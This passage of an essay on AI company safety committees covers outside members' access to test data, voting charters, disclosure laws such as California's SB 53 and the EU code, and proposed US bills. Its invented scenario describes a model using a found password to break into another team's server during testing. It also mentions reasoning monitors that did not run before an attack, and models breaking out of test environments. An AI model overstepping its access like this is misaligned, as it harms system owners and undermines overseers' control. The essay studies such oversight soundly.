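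Not every member has to be a technical expert if the staff are. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal knowledge. They also note that senior people find it easier to get information and influence decisions, which matters most on a board that can only advise. A few "celebrities" may help the company's publicity, but an eminent member who can spare only an hour a month will not find a flaw in a test.

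### Reporting rejected advice

Dissent on Chinese boards had consequences because regulators, banks and investors could read about it. For an AI company, Britain's nuclear rule is probably a better model than full publication. Under that rule, an operator that intends to reject its safety committee's advice must tell the regulator why. Publishing everything could reveal security flaws. It could also make members less candid, as it did at the Federal Reserve, or encourage them to posture for reappointment, as some may have done at the Bank of England.

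Reporting privately to a regulator avoids most of this, and the company could publish the vote counts a year later. Even that would be an improvement. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public".

The nuclear rule may be much weaker at an AI company, though. Britain's nuclear regulator knows reactors well and can intervene before the operator acts. If no agency can judge the committee's advice or stop a release, management loses little by reporting that it rejected the advice.

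### One release under two charters

An invented example shows how these choices work together. Six weeks before an AI company plans to release a new model, the model finds a password during a test and uses it to enter another team's server. Engineers change the password and mark the incident resolved. The company's safety committee has five members, all outsiders.

Under the first charter, the five members are part-time, and a release goes ahead unless three of them object. Management gives them an 80-page briefing two days before launch, which mentions "one access incident, resolved" on page 60. One member asks whether the model would do the same thing again, but nobody has checked. Management says a proper test would take two weeks and delaying the launch would cost $40 million. Two members object, two are satisfied and one abstains, so the company releases the model.

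Under the second charter, the same five people have their own staff and see test data as it arrives, and a release needs three votes in favour. The staff read the incident report on the day engineers file it, and ask them to repeat the test with a different password left within reach. The model breaks in again in three of 20 runs. Engineers retrain it and run the test another 20 times without a break-in. A member who knows some statistics points out that this proves little. If the true rate is r, the chance of no break-ins in n runs is

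(1 − r)ⁿ.

A model that breaks in on one run in seven still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without a break-in. The engineers do 300 runs and see no break-ins. To have the same 5 percent chance of passing this longer test, a model could break in on only 1 percent of runs. The committee approves the release unanimously, and the launch takes place on time.

| Route of influence | First charter | Second charter |
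|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory influence | Barely opens, because managers know the committee has no time to check anything | Opens when engineers plan the tests, since they know the staff will read the results |
| Requests for information | Open two days before launch, when the answer would take two weeks | Open on the day of the incident |
| Argument | Opens after management has fixed the launch date | Opens while engineers can still retrain the model |
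| Pivotal vote | The undecided member's abstention lets the release go ahead | An undecided member's abstention would stop the release if the others split 2–2 |
| Public objection or resignation | Opens too late for the public to react before the launch | Opens weeks before launch, and the member knows what the tests showed |

The second committee in this example had more influence than the first, although the votes alone suggest the opposite. The first committee split, with two members objecting. The second had already changed the model by the time it voted 5–0 for management's proposal. It also cost the company much less than a last-minute delay would have, because the extra tests took place while other work on the launch continued.

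The second charter could still fail. The staff might miss the incident report, or the model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. If the staff were on loan from the company and hoped to go back, they might decide not to ask for the second test.

### Do insiders know better?

Employees who build a model will know more about it than any committee. Insiders may also have been better informed at the Bank of England, where by one estimate outsiders' votes seldom changed a decision. If outside members changed decisions as seldom at AI companies, elaborate rules about them would hardly be worth the trouble.

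Unlike the Bank's executives, who do not profit from lowering interest rates, many people at an AI company own shares that could rise in value after a successful release. Outsiders can therefore add something even if they know less, as long as they can check what insiders tell them.

Some insiders are also more cautious than their employer. OpenAI's own safety staff, for example, ran the tests that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A committee can give such employees more power. At banks, the chairs of risk committees talk directly to the chief risk officer, and an AI company could go further by requiring the committee's consent to dismiss the head of safety. This might be one of the most useful things outsiders could do, although nobody has tested it at an AI company.

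### Would a tougher committee learn less?

Adams and Ferreira's argument about friendly boards applies here, because managers who expect the committee to block releases have a reason to tell it less. Direct access to test results reduces this problem, since managers no longer decide what the committee sees. But engineers who know that outsiders read their incident reports may still write fewer of them, and the company's lawyers may encourage this because a court could later order the company to hand the reports over.

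Sometimes the information a committee needs does not exist. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even with access to every file in the company, a committee could not have seen those monitoring records. The committee therefore needs some say over what the company monitors, and should treat a missing record as a reason to withhold approval. Managers who withhold information would then risk delaying their own launch.

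### What if rivals do not wait?

Delay is expensive when competitors release new models every few weeks, and it may not even prevent the harm. Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability p, a delay would find and fix the flaw with probability r, and the flaw would otherwise cause harm worth L. Let s be the share of that harm that would not happen anyway through rivals' models. A delay that costs C is worthwhile for society if

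p × r × s × L > C.

In an invented example, a two-week delay costs $100 million, p is 5 percent, r is 50 percent and L is $10 billion. If rivals' models would cause none of the harm, s is 1 and the delay is worth $250 million. If their models would cause 70 percent of it anyway, s is 0.3 and the delay is worth $75 million, which is less than it costs, so the company should go ahead.

The objection is good when the danger is a skill that criminals can already get from other public models. It is much weaker when the danger is a fault in this model, such as a tendency to break out of its test environment, because a rival's release doesn't make that fault less harmful.

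Managers will usually undervalue the benefit of waiting. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the $250 million benefit is worth only $25 million to it, and it will release the model even though the delay would be worthwhile for everyone else. A committee allowed to consider only public safety has the opposite bias, because it could ignore the cost of delay. This is a reason to give the committee information early, so that it seldom has to choose between safety and the launch date.

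### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe what the law firm ZwillGen calls "internal governance controls", but the law does not require companies to have a safety committee or to put outsiders on it. Developers must disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they may report that none did.

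The law's protection for whistleblowers may be its most useful part for outside directors. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and must share these reports with their directors at least once a quarter. This gives outside directors a source of information that does not depend on management's briefings, though they could wait up to three months for a report, which is a long time if a model is dangerous.

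Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the act a "foundational but limited regulatory regime" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

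Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks them to make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing serious risks, separately from the executives who manage those risks. It also asks for adequate staff, money and access to information, and for internal or external checks that the system works. These requirements are sensible, but a company can meet them without giving outsiders a veto over releases.

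A weakness of rules of this kind is that they give a company a reason to promise less in its published framework, since California can penalise it for breaking that framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's existing Preparedness Framework. In the older document OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations, while in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also applies mainly to publicly released models, so it largely leaves out the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face attack.

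### Outsiders placed by law

Members of Congress have proposed requiring AI companies to let outsiders in. In November 2026 Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

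A fuller draft followed in early December. It would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal or external use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which should make them pay for a larger share of the harm they cause.

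These evaluators would have no seat or vote on a committee, so they would not be external members of one. But they would meet several conditions that committees struggle to meet: the company couldn't choose or dismiss them, they would see the models before management had written a summary, and their objections could reach someone with the power to stop the release.

Davis-Besse is a reason not to expect too much from this arrangement, since the regulator's own inspector there failed to follow up the acid on the reactor. An evaluator inside an AI company could make the same mistake, or come to see problems as the company's engineers do. The Commerce Secretary is also a politician, who might ignore a good warning or block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A committee that can itself refuse approval gives some protection if the Secretary ignores a warning, but none if the Secretary blocks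 a model for unrelated reasons.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes embedding federal examiners with full access to facilities and models, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions. The two could be hard to separate, because choosing a release date is a business decision that can affect national security.

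Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check the models in place of government staff. If the developer chooses and pays these organisations, they will have the same reason to be agreeable as a director who owes her seat to the chief executive. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A safety committee would benefit if those auditors reported to it as well as to management.

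None of the three bills is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the emergency power to halt models would apply almost immediately. Companies could give their own committees staff, test data and a right of approval much sooner. A committee would still be useful after such a law took effect, because it could refuse a release on weaker evidence than a government would need to defend a ban in court. The committee would also make better decisions if the law allowed the evaluators to show it their results.
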